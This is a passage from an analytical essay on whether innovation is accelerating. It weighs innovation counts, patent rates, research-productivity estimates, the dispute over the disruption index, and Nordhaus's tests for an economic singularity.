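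In Adler's article, Kurzweil objects that the list is arbitrary and has no basis as a measure of innovation. The objection is fair, although Kurzweil's own chart also relies on lists of milestones. A chronology has limited space, and if its compilers gave each recent decade a roughly equal share, the count would stay nearly flat while population quadrupled. Innovations per person would then fall regardless of how much people invented. A bias towards recent events would instead hide some of a real decline. Nobody has measured either effect for this list.

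John Smart, president of the Acceleration Studies Foundation, expects a singularity between 2040 and 2080 but accepts Huebner's findings with a reservation. He told Adler that more and more progress takes place "under the hood", in computation that people no longer notice. Designing and building a modern car takes an enormous amount of computation, none of which appears in a chronology as an innovation. Bailey (2005) makes Smart's point more concretely in *Creative Accounting*, noting that a Model T and a Toyota Prius are both cars but contain very different technology.

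Huebner replied to Smart that it makes no difference whether people or machines produce an innovation, and that an innovation is probably minor if the people who chronicle technology don't notice it. Each unnoticed step may be minor, but thousands of them can add up to something large. The cost of computing, for example, at times fell by more than half in a single year through a long series of improvements that few historians would list one by one. But nineteenth-century engineers also made countless small improvements to steam engines that no chronology records, so Smart's objection works only if the unrecorded share of progress has grown. That is plausible for software, but Smart gives no figures.

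The nanotechnology pioneer Eric Drexler would track capabilities instead of lists of innovations, such as the speed of transport, the bandwidth of communications and the cost of computation. He concedes that only some of these have improved exponentially, so this approach does not give a single answer either. Drexler also told Adler that nanotechnology would take progress well above Huebner's curve, because he saw no physical or economic obstacle to desktop machines that build products atom by atom. He allowed many years for the research, so his prediction remains open even though no such machines exist two decades later.

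Lists compiled by other people show a similar pattern. According to the Adam Smith Institute, Woodley found a correlation of 0.865 between Huebner's series and figures from Charles Murray's book *Human Accomplishment*, which ranks contributions partly by how much space encyclopaedias give to each person. The correlation was 0.853 with an index that Gary (1993) drew from Isaac Asimov's *Chronology of Science and Discovery*. Measured per person, Gary's index fell roughly fivefold in a century.

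With population up nearly fourfold, a fivefold decline per person means the absolute count fell by about a quarter, whereas Huebner's curve shows a 42% rise. The two indexes still correlate well, but high correlations are easy to get between series that rise for centuries and then fall. Murray's inventory also stops at 1950, so it cannot confirm anything about the half-century in which the bell curve and the exponential diverge.

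*Inventive processes in nature* gives another count per billion people, but changes method partway through. The first seven points come from a timeline of historic inventions, and the last two from patent applications, on the assumption that 2% of them come into real use. Assuming 3% instead would raise both recent points by half, so the comparison between past and present depends largely on that assumption.

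### Patents per person

Huebner used patents as a second test because they avoid two problems with the first. The US Patent Office records exactly how many patents it grants each year, so no historian has to judge what counts. Dividing patents granted to US residents by the US population also keeps poor countries out of the denominator. He found that patents per person peaked in 1916 and had declined overall since then, with an upswing in the 1990s. He concluded that the series looked more like a bell curve than an exponential.

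Huebner's last data point was an average for 1990 to 1999, which hid how steeply patents per person were rising. By the end of the decade, they were about 30% above that average. Bailey reports that Smart used newer data and found that the rate had recovered to 95% of its peak.

We can extend Huebner's series with the U.S. Patent and Trademark Office's *U.S. Patent Activity* (2008), a later edition of his source, and with *U.S. Granted Patents* (2021) from FRED, the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis's database. The table shows patents of all types granted to US residents, divided by Census Bureau population estimates.

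| Year | Patents to US residents | Per million people |
|---|---|---|
| 1916 | 41,884 | 411 |
| 1932 | 49,072 | 393 |
| 1947 | 20,676 | 143 |
| 1983 | 36,289 | 155 |
| 1999 | 94,040 | 337 |
| 2012 | 134,187 | 428 |
| 2019 | 186,118 | 567 |
| 2020 | 183,147 | 552 |

The rate passed its 1916 peak in 2012 and was 38% above it by 2019. Design patents, which protect only a product's appearance, do not account for the rise. Utility patents, which protect inventions, reached 509 per million people in 2019, according to FRED's figures. The 1916 figure was at most 430, even including all those granted to foreigners.

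The rate has fallen since. The National Science Board's *Translation to Impact* (2026), which counts patents by owner instead of by the inventor's residence, reports that utility patents granted to Americans fell from 179,000 in 2019 to 152,000 in 2024. That is still about 447 per million people. Total grants, including those to foreigners, barely changed in 2025, according to the patent data company IFI CLAIMS (2026).

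The bell curve has therefore failed for patents. It has a single peak, but the series fell by nearly two thirds between 1916 and 1947, stayed low for decades and then rose to a record. This rise does not show that Americans are more inventive than they were in 1916, because the number of patents also depends on the law and on the office that grants them.

The US patent office granted 752 patents in the year before a new patent law took effect in 1836, and 436 in the year after. Grants of utility patents to US residents rose by 31% between 2009 and 2010. Inventiveness cannot have changed that quickly, so the office was presumably working faster. The long recovery in patenting began soon after 1982, when Congress sent all patent appeals to a single new court. *Patent Law's Short-Lived Era of Normalcy* (2026) reports that patent lawsuits in 1980 were usually between competitors in mechanical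 or chemical industries, while today a large fraction concern computers and communications, and companies that make no products file about half of all patent suits. A patent that a company acquires in order to sue is poor evidence of a new technology.

This objection applies to the decline as much as to the recovery. If changes in law and practice could double or triple the rate after 1983, they could also have contributed to its fall after 1932. Anyone who dismisses the recent record for this reason should also give little weight to Huebner's original bell curve.

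The choice between a total and a rate per person also matters here. *U.S. Patents Granted*, a chart in Kurzweil's 2005 book, uses the same Patent Office table as Huebner but shows the number of utility patents without dividing by population. That number rose 3.6-fold between 1916 and 2000, while US residents received about 16% fewer patents per person. Part of the difference arose because foreigners' share of patents grew from about 8% to nearly half. Kurzweil's chart therefore reflects worldwide interest in the American market as well as invention.

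A better measure would give important patents more weight. The economists Kelly, Papanikolaou and colleagues do this by giving high scores to patents whose wording differs from earlier patents but resembles later ones, which suggests that they introduced something others took up. According to the World Economic Forum's *What's next for the future of American innovation?* (2018), the method needs five years of patents before and after each one, so it covers 1840 to 2010 and leaves out early inventions such as the cotton gin. The scores broadly agree with rankings by citations and with historians' lists of important patents. Unlike citations, they also allow comparisons between patents from different eras.

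By this measure, American innovation came in three waves, led by electricity and transport in the 1880s, chemicals and electricity in the 1920s and 1930s, and computers and communications after 1980. The first wave fits Huebner's golden age reasonably well, but a single bell curve cannot account for the other two. Kelly and colleagues also find that their indices predict productivity growth, which is some reason to think the indices measure more than how lawyers write patents. Still, their data cover one country, and a wave of American patents could coincide with falling innovation per person worldwide.

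### A limit of technology or of the brain

Adler reports that Huebner pictured technology as a tree. The trunk and main branches are broad fields such as transport and energy, and people are now filling in the twigs and leaves. Huebner felt that they had already found most of the main branches. A count of events cannot confirm this impression, because a new branch and a new leaf each add one to the total.

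Huebner also offers a quite different interpretation, in which the human brain is the limit. People now receive far more information than they can process, so sending them more does not make them more inventive. On this reading, plenty of technology may be left to discover, but people are increasingly unable to discover it. Huebner names several inventions that might raise the rate of innovation again, including tools that filter information, improvements to the brain, highly intelligent genetically engineered organisms and artificial intelligence.

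This alternative changes what his data imply for a singularity. A machine that outperforms every human inventor would soon run out of things to invent if technology is 85% complete, but it would remove the limit if the limit is the human brain. Both interpretations predict the same decline in innovation per person as long as people do all the inventing, so the chronology can't show which is correct. Vinge and Yudkowsky assume something close to the second when they treat human intelligence as the bottleneck.

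Smart suggested a third explanation in his review of Huebner. As people satisfy their needs for housing, transport and other basics, they may care less about new technology and turn to social life, status, entertainment and self-esteem. Innovation in these areas is hard to quantify, so it might be missing from the count, which is Smart's earlier objection again. Or people might want less innovation, and a cleverer inventor would not necessarily remove that limit on demand.

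If AI systems begin to make many of the innovations that historians record, innovation per person will become harder to interpret. Huebner would count their inventions, since he told Adler that the source doesn't matter, but he would still divide the total by the number of people alone. The measure could therefore reach a record high even if each of a billion AI researchers achieved very little.

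## Research productivity and harder ideas

Huebner divided the number of innovations by the world's population, but most people never try to invent anything. A stricter test is to divide progress by the number of researchers. Bloom and colleagues did this for several industries and for the whole US economy. Their 2020 article is the best evidence so far on whether the average researcher achieves more than in the past.

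"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" measures research effort by dividing spending on research and development by the wages of highly educated workers. This gives the number of researchers the money could have hired. Dividing by consumer prices would be misleading, because if salaries double, twice the money buys the same amount of research. The paper then calculates research productivity by dividing the growth rate of whatever the research is supposed to improve by this effort.

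This approach judges ideas by their results instead of counting them. Cowen and Southwood (2019), in *Is the rate of scientific progress slowing down?*, contrast Leonardo da Vinci's drawing of a flying machine, which had no practical effect, with the heavy plough, a much duller invention that fed many people. Only the plough would raise productivity. However, a good idea that nobody adopts counts for nothing, so measured research productivity can also fall because firms make poor use of ideas.

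### From computer chips to the whole economy

Between the 1930s and the 2000s, US research effort rose about 23-fold, or 4.3% a year, while the growth rate of total factor productivity (output relative to the labour and capital used, a common proxy for technology) fell by almost half. Research productivity therefore fell about 41-fold, halving every 13 or 14 years. Most of that fall comes from the extra researchers, and slower growth accounts for less than a factor of two.

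One objection is that the economy now makes many more kinds of product. Suppose a country goes from 100 researchers working on ten products to 1,000 working on a hundred. Each product still has ten researchers, and if each improves as fast as before, the growth rate stays the same. Research productivity for the whole country then falls to a tenth of what it was, even though ideas have not become harder to find. To rule out this explanation, Bloom and colleagues looked at single products and technologies.

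| Case | Period | Research effort | Research productivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors on a chip | 1971–2014 | up 18-fold | down 18-fold |
| Corn yields | 1969–2009 | up 23-fold | down about 50-fold |
| Soybean yields | 1969–2009 | up 23-fold | down 19-fold |
| New drugs approved in the US | 1970–2015 | up 9-fold | down 5-fold |
| Whole US economy | 1930s–2000s | up 23-fold | down 41-fold |

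The chip case is the simplest because the growth rate barely changed. Transistor density doubled about every two years throughout, a growth rate of 35% a year. If we set research effort in 1971 at 1, productivity was 35 points of growth per unit of effort. By 2014 effort was 18 and growth was still 35%, so productivity was 35/18, or about 1.9. A chart of Moore's law shows the steady growth in density but not the growing workforce needed to sustain it.

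The crop figures in the table count only research on the seeds themselves. If research on protecting crops from pests and disease also counts, effort on corn rose only about fivefold and productivity fell about twelvefold. For medicine, Bloom and colleagues also compared years of life saved with the number of clinical trials and publications. Cancer research became more productive between 1975 and the mid-1980s, then much less productive, so the decline isn't steady in every field.

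The estimated 41-fold fall in research productivity across the whole economy may be too large or too small, but no plausible correction would turn it into a rise. Official figures for research spending probably missed more of the inventing in the 1930s, when more of it took place in workshops and on factory floors, so they would exaggerate the rise in research effort. But American firms use ideas from abroad, where research has expanded greatly, and leaving that research out would understate the rise.

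### The research equation

Economists often describe research with an extended form of A' = B·L·A^φ, the version of Kremer's equation that Jones preferred:

dA/dt = δ S^λ A^φ

Research effort, S, takes the place of population, and δ is a constant. The exponent λ (lambda) determines how much progress increases when more people do research at once. With λ = 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles progress. With λ = 0.5, it increases progress by only about 41%, perhaps because some teams duplicate one another's work.

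The exponent φ has the same meaning as before. If it is below zero, the loss of easy discoveries slows research more than past knowledge speeds it up. If it is between zero and one, each researcher adds more every year in absolute terms but less as a percentage of existing knowledge, so "ideas are getting harder to find" can be true even when every researcher contributes more than before.

Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate:

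growth rate of A = δ S^λ / A^(1−φ)

If φ is below one, the denominator rises as technology improves. With a fixed number of researchers, growth therefore fades towards zero, although technology itself never stops improving. To keep the growth rate constant, research effort has to grow at a rate that satisfies

λ × growth rate of S = (1 − φ) × growth rate of A

The economist Paul Romer's influential model of growth uses φ = 1 and λ = 1, so growth is proportional to the number of researchers. Ritter (2026) writes in *What Does It Mean for Science to Slow Down?* that postwar American data completely contradict this prediction. The number of researchers increased 23-fold, so growth should have become 23 times faster, but it slowed.

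We can use the condition above to estimate φ for chips. Effort grew by about 6.7% a year and density by 35%. If λ is 1, then 1 − φ = 6.7/35, or 0.19, and φ is about 0.8. For the whole economy, technology grew by roughly 1.6% a year while research productivity fell by 5.1% a year. That makes 1 − φ about 3.1 and φ about −2.1.

| | Chips | Whole US economy |
|---|---|---|
| Improvement over the period | about 3 millionfold | about 3-fold |
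| Fall in research productivity | 18-fold | 41-fold |
| φ if λ = 1 | 0.8 | −2.1 |
| φ if λ = 0.5 | 0.9 | −0.8 |
| Extra effort needed per doubling of technology (λ = 1) | 14% | about 760% |

The two falls in research productivity look similar, but chip researchers achieved far more. Each time chip density doubled, keeping up the pace took only 14% more researchers, whereas each doubling of productivity in the economy as a whole meant that more than eight times as many were needed.

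Part of this gap comes from the choice of units. If a chip's usefulness rises only with the tenth root of its density, usefulness grew by 3.5% a year instead of 35%, and the same calculation gives a φ of −0.9. The estimates also vary a good deal with λ, which nobody has measured well because a growing workforce that duplicates its own work looks much like a fixed one running out of ideas. So φ is probably well below one for the economy, but its exact value is unknown.

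### Acceleration with falling productivity

Even a 41-fold fall in research productivity does not rule out a singularity if better technology brings in enough new researchers. The table shows an economy in which technology initially grows at 1% a year, with φ = −2.1 and λ = 1.

| Research effort | Growth rate in year 50 | Growth rate in year 100 | Technology in year 100 | Fall in research productivity |
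|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0.4% | 0.2% | 1.6 | 4-fold |
| Grows 1% a year | 0.5% | 0.4% | 1.8 | 6-fold |
| Grows 3.1% a year | 1% | 1% | 2.7 | 22-fold |
| Grows 4.3% a year | 1.3% | 1.4% | 3.6 | 53-fold |
| Rises with the fourth power of technology | 1.8% | 10% | 13 | about 2,800-fold |

In the last row, research effort increases sixteenfold each time technology doubles. Growth is hyperbolic, and A becomes infinite in year 111. Research productivity also falls furthest in this row, because it falls as technology advances, and technology advances most here. With a constant workforce, research productivity falls only fourfold, but growth slows toward zero. The size of the fall in research productivity therefore does not indicate whether growth will speed up.

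The finding counts heavily against any forecast in which a fixed number of human researchers speeds up progress simply because they have more knowledge to build on, which would require φ above one. Kurzweil's account of technology speeding up its own development requires φ = 1 before any rise in resources is added. The estimates for chips, 0.8 and 0.9, are slightly below one, and those for the whole economy are far below it.

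Forecasts in which technology enlarges the research workforce remain possible even if ideas get harder to find. If research effort rises with the kth power of technology, growth speeds up when λk + φ is greater than one. With the estimates above, k has to exceed 3.1. In Kremer's Malthusian model, population rose with the cube of technology, so k was 3, just below the threshold. The estimates are far too rough for that small difference to be meaningful, but they suggest that modern ideas are hard enough to find that even the old link between food and births might no longer produce much acceleration. For chips, k would have to exceed only about 0.2. The later question of whether AI research can sustain itself depends on a similar condition, that the returns to research exceed one.

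### Are papers and patents becoming less disruptive?

Bloom and colleagues infer the difficulty of ideas from growth. Park, Leahey and Funk (2023) tried to observe ideas more directly, by looking at how later work cites them. In *Papers and patents are becoming less disruptive over time*, they used a score called the CD index to analyse 25 million papers from 1945 to 2010 and 3.9 million US patents from 1976 to 2010.

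The index compares three groups of later papers: those that cite only the paper in question (F), those that cite both it and something in its reference list (B), and those that cite only its references (R). The score is

CD = (F − B) / (F + B + R)

and runs from −1 to 1. If six later papers cite only the new paper, two cite it along with its predecessors and two cite only the predecessors, the score is (6 − 2)/10, or 0.4. A high score means that people no longer feel any need to cite what came before. Watson and Crick's paper on the structure of DNA, which displaced a rival model, scores 0.62. A Nobel-winning paper by Kohn and Sham, which built on existing theorems about electrons, scores −0.22.

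Between 1945 and 2010, average scores fell from 0.52 to 0.04 in the social sciences and from 0.36 to zero in the physical sciences. Average scores for drug and medical patents fell from 0.38 in 1980 to 0.03 in 2010. Words such as "produce" and "determine" became less common in titles, and words such as "improve" and "enhance" became more common.

However, the number of highly disruptive papers and patents hardly changed. The average fell because less disruptive ones became more numerous. The number of highly disruptive ones is more relevant here than the average. If each breakthrough raises technology by a fixed percentage, a constant number each year gives steady exponential growth, however disruptive the average paper is. Because the research workforce grew rapidly, a constant number also means fewer breakthroughs per researcher, which agrees with Bloom and colleagues.

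Park and colleagues doubt that a shortage of easy discoveries explains the decline, because very different fields are unlikely to run out of them at similar rates. Critics soon alleged a fault common to all the data, which would also produce similar declines in every field.

The argument starts from papers with no recorded references. For such a paper, B and R are both zero, so a single citation gives it the maximum score of 1. Suppose the true average is 0.05 in every year, but the share of records without references falls from 30% to 2% as databases improve. The measured average then falls from about 0.34 to 0.07, even though science has not changed.

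In *Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science*, Holst, Algaba and colleagues (2024) found that the original data included 972,161 papers and 142,362 patents with a disruptiveness score of exactly 1. A bug in plotting software had left these documents out of the published histograms, but the averages included them. When they were removed, the decline in disruptiveness almost disappeared for papers and shrank substantially for patents. The researchers also checked a sample of the documents recorded as having no references and found that 93% of the papers and 98% of the patents did have references.

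In their reply, *Robust Evidence for Declining Disruptiveness* (2025), Park, Leahey and Funk showed that the critics had taken their sample from a different and much messier database. A fifth of the entries they could classify were not research, and the database included obituaries, editorials and 456 *For Dummies* guides. Of the 48 sampled papers that also appeared in the 2023 study's database, 45 had their references correctly recorded there. When Park and colleagues ran the critics' own statistical model, which treats papers without references separately, disruptiveness scores still fell by 0.082 for papers between 1945 and 2010 and by 0.155 for patents between 1980 and 2010.

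They describe 0.082 as equal to the gap between an average paper and a Nobel-winning one, but it is only about a fifth of the original falls of 0.36 and 0.48. The comparison also reflects the low scores of Nobel-winning papers, which average 0.131 and so cast some doubt on the index. For patents, roughly half of the original fall remains. These comparisons are rough because the model adjusts for other things too. Still, both sides could be mostly right if the decline is real but, at least for papers, much smaller than the 2023 headlines suggested.

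*Nature* published the critique and the reply together in August 2026. By then the critics claimed in their title only that data errors "can partially drive" the decline, although VUB, the Brussels university where most of them work, still reported that correcting the errors removes almost all of it. INSEAD, Park's business school, reported that the decline remains large. In *Disruption eruption*, Curry and Waltman (2026) used the dispute to argue for more open research methods. That seems fair, since Park and colleagues could not release the licensed records others would need to repeat their analysis exactly. In October, Curry (2026) wrote in *Meta Morsels 3* that the matter was still not fully resolved but that there were signs of a possible compromise.

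Other critics object to the index itself. Petersen, Arroyave and Pammolli (2024), in *The disruption index suffers from citation inflation*, argue that it falls automatically as research output grows. This is plausible given the formula, because longer reference lists make later papers more likely to cite at least one of a paper's predecessors, which raises B and R and moves the score away from 1. Larrègue and Gingras (2026), in *The disruption index does not measure scientific innovation*, reject the index altogether as a measure of innovation.

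Some evidence of a decline doesn't depend on citations. *Is Innovation Becoming Less Disruptive?* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) lists 105 studies, most of which report a decline. One analysed the text of US patents and found that average disruptive potential had fallen to about a quarter of its peak by 2010. Others found declines in measures of how often firms displace one another, and in the designs of cars and mobile phones. The exceptions include AI research after 2014 and highly disruptive patents after 2008, especially in information technology. The studies are less independent than their number suggests, because Park, Leahey and Funk are among the paper's five authors and many of the studies apply similar indices to overlapping databases. But missing references cannot affect the text and product studies, so I would not attribute the whole decline to bad data.

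### Harder to find or harder to use

Using the wording of American patents, Kelly and colleagues found a third wave of breakthroughs after 1980, just when the average patent was becoming less disruptive. The two methods give broadly consistent results for individual inventions. Park and colleagues report that 37 landmark patents on Kelly's list average 0.270 on the CD index, against 0.123 for patents in general. The trends differ at least partly because the waves are based on counts of the best patents, while the average also includes the rapidly growing number of ordinary ones.

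A wave of breakthroughs might have raised economic growth more than it did. Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation in *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*. They followed the patents of all US firms over 45 years and split research productivity into two steps, from research to patents and from patents to growth.

In the first step, they find that firms obtain more patents per unit of research input than they used to, and that an extra unit of research yields at least as many patents as before. In the second step, firms whose patenting grows faster still have faster productivity growth, by about as much as before. But the productivity growth that remains after accounting for patents has declined for firms in general.

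If this is right, Bloom and colleagues have attributed to researchers a slowdown that began outside research. An essay in the magazine Asterisk similarly suggests that ideas may have become harder to sell rather than harder to find.

The weak point is the use of patents to measure ideas. American patenting rose sharply after the legal changes of the early 1980s, near the start of the 45 years, so more patents per researcher could mean that firms patent smaller ideas. The steady link between patents and productivity growth is only partial evidence against this. An increase in trivial patents should have weakened the link, but the link compares firms with one another. If every firm obtained twice as many patents, each half as important, the firms that patented most would still grow fastest. The chip figures are also hard to dismiss, because density is a physical quantity that does not depend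 on how well firms sell their products.

Simple counts of output are even less useful. Matthews (2025), in *Are groundbreaking science discoveries becoming harder to find?*, reports a calculation by the information scientist Vincent Larivière that papers per researcher roughly doubled between 1996 and 2023, but this doesn't show that science became twice as productive. *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Scientific Research* (2026) counts at least five ways of measuring research productivity and notes that they don't rise and fall together. It adds that the alternatives to the harder-ideas explanation have also drawn criticism.

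The disagreement matters for forecasts that rely on machines doing research. *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth*, from the Economic Innovation Group, a think tank, argues that if Bloom and colleagues are right, the remedy for slow growth is more researchers, which AI could supply in large numbers. If Fort and colleagues are right, more researchers would still produce more ideas, but something else would keep holding back growth. Fort and colleagues' result therefore makes rapid technological progress look easier, but makes rapid economic growth, such as output doubling every year, look harder.

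Even on Bloom and colleagues' account, it is hard to raise growth permanently by adding researchers. With φ at −2.1, a single doubling of research effort doubles the growth rate at first, but the gain fades as technology advances. For the growth rate to stay higher, research effort must keep growing at a faster rate than before.

### The supply of human researchers

Research effort in the United States grew by 4.3% a year while the population grew by only a little over 1%. Most of the increase therefore came from moving a larger share of people into research and educating more of them for it. This can't continue indefinitely, because the share cannot exceed 100% and will presumably stop rising long before that.

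Kenny (2023), in *The Ultimate Resource is Peaking*, expects both sources of growth to weaken. World population is approaching its peak, and education levels in rich countries are rising much more slowly than before. The title refers to the economist Julian Simon, who argued that people are the ultimate resource and took rising wages as evidence that people were becoming scarcer. When wages rise, research budgets have to grow even faster to pay for more researchers.

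The researchers who remain may also achieve less. The inventor of the stirrup had to know about horses, leather and ironworking, but developing a Covid-19 vaccine required doctoral-level knowledge of RNA and much else. Kenny argues that people now take longer to reach the frontier and then have to work in larger teams, which take time to coordinate. In the research equation, the longer training lowers φ and the time spent coordinating probably lowers λ. The ageing of the research workforce also reduces its productivity.

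Kenny concludes that technological progress will slow considerably but not stop, which is consistent with the equation. If research effort stopped growing today, with technology improving at 1% a year and φ at −2.1, the growth rate would halve in about 32 years and fall to a quarter after a century. With φ at −0.8 and λ at 0.5, halving would take about 56 years. Human researchers alone are therefore a poor basis for any forecast of acceleration, even if Bloom and colleagues have exaggerated how hard ideas are to find.

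Many people who could do research still never get the chance. Kenny's main recommendation is to reduce discrimination in who has the opportunity to innovate. If this tripled the number of researchers over 25 years, research effort would grow by 4.4% a year, about as fast as it did in twentieth-century America. After that, the pool of potential researchers would be used up.

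## Nordhaus's tests for an economic singularity

Economic growth can accelerate without more researchers or faster innovation. *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (Nordhaus, 2017) describes an economy in which computers improve by the same percentage every year and gradually take over production from people. That constant rate of improvement applies to an increasing share of the economy, so the growth rate rises without limit.

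Nordhaus, the Nobel laureate whose estimates of computing costs appeared earlier, works out the conditions under which cheap computing would transform the whole economy, then looks for signs of them in American statistics. He does not predict that this transformation will happen. He counts economic growth above 20% a year as a singularity, so his definition does not require infinite growth.

### Growth from a constant rate of improvement

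The model has two inputs, labour (L) and information capital (K), such as computers and software. A is now the productivity of information capital, not of technology in general, and it grows at a constant rate h. Output is Y, and

Y = F(AK, L)

dK/dt = sY − δK

People invest a share s of output in new capital, and a fraction δ of existing capital wears out each year. Output then grows at

growth of Y = α(h + growth of K) + (1 − α)n

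where n is the growth rate of the workforce and α is the percentage by which output rises when effective capital, AK, rises by 1%. In competitive markets, α also equals capital's share of national income.

Whether α rises or falls depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how readily firms replace workers with machines. If capital becomes 1% cheaper relative to labour and the elasticity is 1.25, firms use 1.25% more capital per worker, so capital's share of income rises. With an elasticity of 0.8, they use only 0.8% more, and capital's share falls.

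The table follows from these equations with a constant workforce and information capital that improves by 10% a year, as in Nordhaus's example. It assumes that capital starts with a third of income and is worth three years' output, that people invest a fifth of output, and that 5% of capital wears out each year. (The growth rates are continuous.)

| Year | Capital's share, elasticity 1.25 | Growth of output, elasticity 1.25 | Capital's share, elasticity 0.8 | Growth of output, elasticity 0.8 |
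|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 3.9% | 33% | 3.9% |
| 20 | 46% | 6.9% | 21% | 2.7% |
| 40 | 63% | 13% | 12% | 1.5% |
| 60 | 83% | 28% | 7% | 0.8% |
| 80 | 98% | 94% | 4% | 0.5% |

With an elasticity of 1.25, output eventually becomes almost proportional to effective capital. Writing Y = cAK, where c is a constant, gives

growth of Y = h − δ + scA

Because A rises exponentially, the growth rate does too. This surprised Nordhaus, so he ran a simulation to check for a mistake, and growth went off his chart after about 70 years. Kurzweil also derived this kind of growth, which is called double exponential. *A Finite-Time Technological Singularity Model With Artificial Intelligence Self-Improvement* (2020) notes that Nordhaus does not distinguish this from growth that becomes infinite at a finite date.

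Capital takes decades to dominate because the ratio of capital's income to labour's rises only with the fifth root of effective capital per worker. Effective capital per worker has to rise 32-fold to double the ratio, and about 33,000-fold to take capital's share of income from a third to 80%. Workers' share eventually falls almost to zero, but their wages still grow four-fifths as fast as output. By year 80 of Nordhaus's simulation, wages are tripling annually.

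If the elasticity is below one, production still needs people, however cheap computing becomes. Growth falls towards the workforce's growth rate, which is zero in the table, and output per worker can never exceed about five times its starting level. If the elasticity is exactly one, capital's share stays at a third and growth settles at 5% a year.

Hanson, in *Failed Singularity Model*, notes that growth accelerates in this model "even though the rate of innovation never changes". This is true of computers, which improve by 10% a year throughout, but not quite true of technology as economists usually measure it. If they count machines without adjusting for quality, total factor productivity grows at h, the rate at which computers improve, times capital's share. Its growth therefore rises from about 3% to nearly 10% a year as computers take over. Any growth beyond that comes from building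 more machines.

Nordhaus's model contains no researchers, so the fact that new ideas are getting harder to find matters only if it slows the improvement of computers. He assumes that this improvement continues. *Data-Driven Automation* (2026) drops that assumption and relies instead on data that the economy accumulates as it grows. More data makes capital more productive, possibly with steeply diminishing returns. Data and capital each help to produce more of the other, and together they make output infinite at a finite date, though neither could sustain runaway growth alone.

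### Why consumer demand is not enough

Cheap computing could also raise growth by changing what people buy. Suppose they buy only information, which gets 10% cheaper to produce each year, and handicrafts, which never get cheaper. If people spend a larger share of their money on information as its price falls, it eventually makes up nearly all consumption, which then grows by almost 10% a year. If they spend a smaller share on it, most of their money eventually goes to handicrafts and growth stalls, which economists call Baumol's cost disease.

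Even in the favourable case, consumption growth rises no higher than 10%. It is an average of the growth rates of the things people consume, so it cannot exceed the highest of those rates. Growth in production has no such limit, because people can use computers to make more computers.

Nordhaus compared prices and spending for 89 categories of American consumption since 1929. The categories whose prices fell fastest have tended to lose a little of their share of spending, and this shift in demand has lowered overall growth by about 0.1 percentage points a year. Telecommunications, internet services and similar products gained share as a group while their prices fell, but the individual products show no consistent pattern.

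### Six tests of production

The elasticity of substitution between capital and labour determines which half of the table applies, and economists do not agree on its value. One study that Nordhaus reviews finds 0.7 for American manufacturing, and another finds about 1.25. His own estimate for American business between 1948 and 2014 is 1.08 if technology favoured neither capital nor labour, but 0.66 if he allows for a steady bias towards one of them. Economists cannot tell from national totals whether a rise in capital's share comes from easy substitution or from technology that favours capital.

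Nordhaus also estimates the elasticity for information-processing equipment from changes in its price and its share of all capital. It was about 1.6 from 1929 to 2015 but 0.7 after 2000. He calls the evidence on elasticity ambiguous. Hanson, commenting on the 2015 draft, judged that the best estimates for capital and labour were below one, which would rule out this kind of singularity.

The evidence from productivity growth, which should be rising if computers were taking over production, is clearer. In data since 1890, American total factor productivity growth rose to a peak in the 1950s, slowed sharply after 1970 and averaged 1.0% a year from 2000 to 2014. In a passage from his 2024 book quoted in the Foundation for American Innovation's *Kurzweilomics Revisited*, Kurzweil concedes that measured productivity growth has slowed since the 1990s and calls this a great economic mystery.

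The economist Robert Gordon, who compiled one of the two productivity series that Nordhaus uses, argues in *The Rise and Fall of American Growth* (2016) that a decline in fundamental inventions may keep growth slow. Electric light and running water, for example, could each transform homes only once. His argument is a good one against extrapolating a historical acceleration, because American productivity growth peaked more than half a century ago.

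Gordon's argument has less force against Nordhaus's mechanism, which needs only one kind of technology to keep improving. If information capital earns 5% of income and improves by 10% a year, it adds half a percentage point to yearly growth. When its share reaches 10%, it adds a full point, but a half-point slowdown in all other technology would offset the increase.

A rising capital share of income is one of the two tests that came out positive. Capital's share rose by about 0.2 percentage points a year after 1990 and by nearly 0.5 points a year after 2000. In Nordhaus's simulation, growth passes 20% when capital's share passes 80%. At the faster rate, the share would pass 80% around 2100, give or take 20 years. Nordhaus does not claim to know why the share rose, and some economists think housing and measurement errors explain much of the increase.

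The other positive result is the rise in information capital's share of all capital, which came mainly from software, research and other intellectual property. The share of computers and related equipment fell in the most recent years of the data. At its average pace since 1960, information capital's share would take more than a century to reach the level at which growth takes off.

Nordhaus's test of the capital-output ratio, or capital per unit of output, showed no sign of a singularity. In his model, effective capital grows faster than output while computers are taking over. Quality-adjusted American capital has instead fallen slowly relative to output since 1960. Information capital rose relative to output, but it was too small a share of total capital to reverse the decline.

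All these results could be wrong if official statistics miss much of the progress in computing, as Google's chief economist, Hal Varian, has argued. Nordhaus checks this by looking at industries that use computers. If airlines, for example, buy computers that are far better than the official figures indicate, they can produce more with what looks like the same equipment, and their measured productivity jumps. Between 1987 and 2014, productivity in the computer and electronics industry grew by 8% a year, but there was no general acceleration in other industries.

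This check cannot detect unmeasured gains that go straight to consumers. Their purchases of information technology were about 2.5% of the economy, and Nordhaus calculates that underestimating progress in these products by 10% a year would lower measured growth by only 0.025 percentage points. The correct figure appears to be 0.25 points (10% of 2.5%), a quarter of the productivity growth he reports for 2000–2014. Even that is far too small to hide a singularity, and a constant error would not hide accelerating growth.

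Two of the six tests in the 2017 draft therefore gave weakly positive results. The list of tests had changed since the 2015 draft, in which Futurism counted seven indicators, including a faster fall in the prices of capital goods. A summary in *Are we approaching the singularity?*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, also mentions accelerating wages. The 2017 list leaves out both and includes mismeasurement.

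The journal version, Nordhaus (2021), keeps the same six subjects but widens the last, which had been a check for measurement errors, to cover any rise in productivity growth that standard accounts miss. Nordhaus still concludes that the singularity is not near, though he now calls the conclusion "tentative" and offers the tests as a source of early warnings.

### The indicators in 2026

The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* applies that idea using 12 indicators, which it updates monthly. It keeps the tests of productivity growth, capital's share and information capital's share. It drops elasticity and unmeasured productivity because nobody produces regular, reliable estimates of them.

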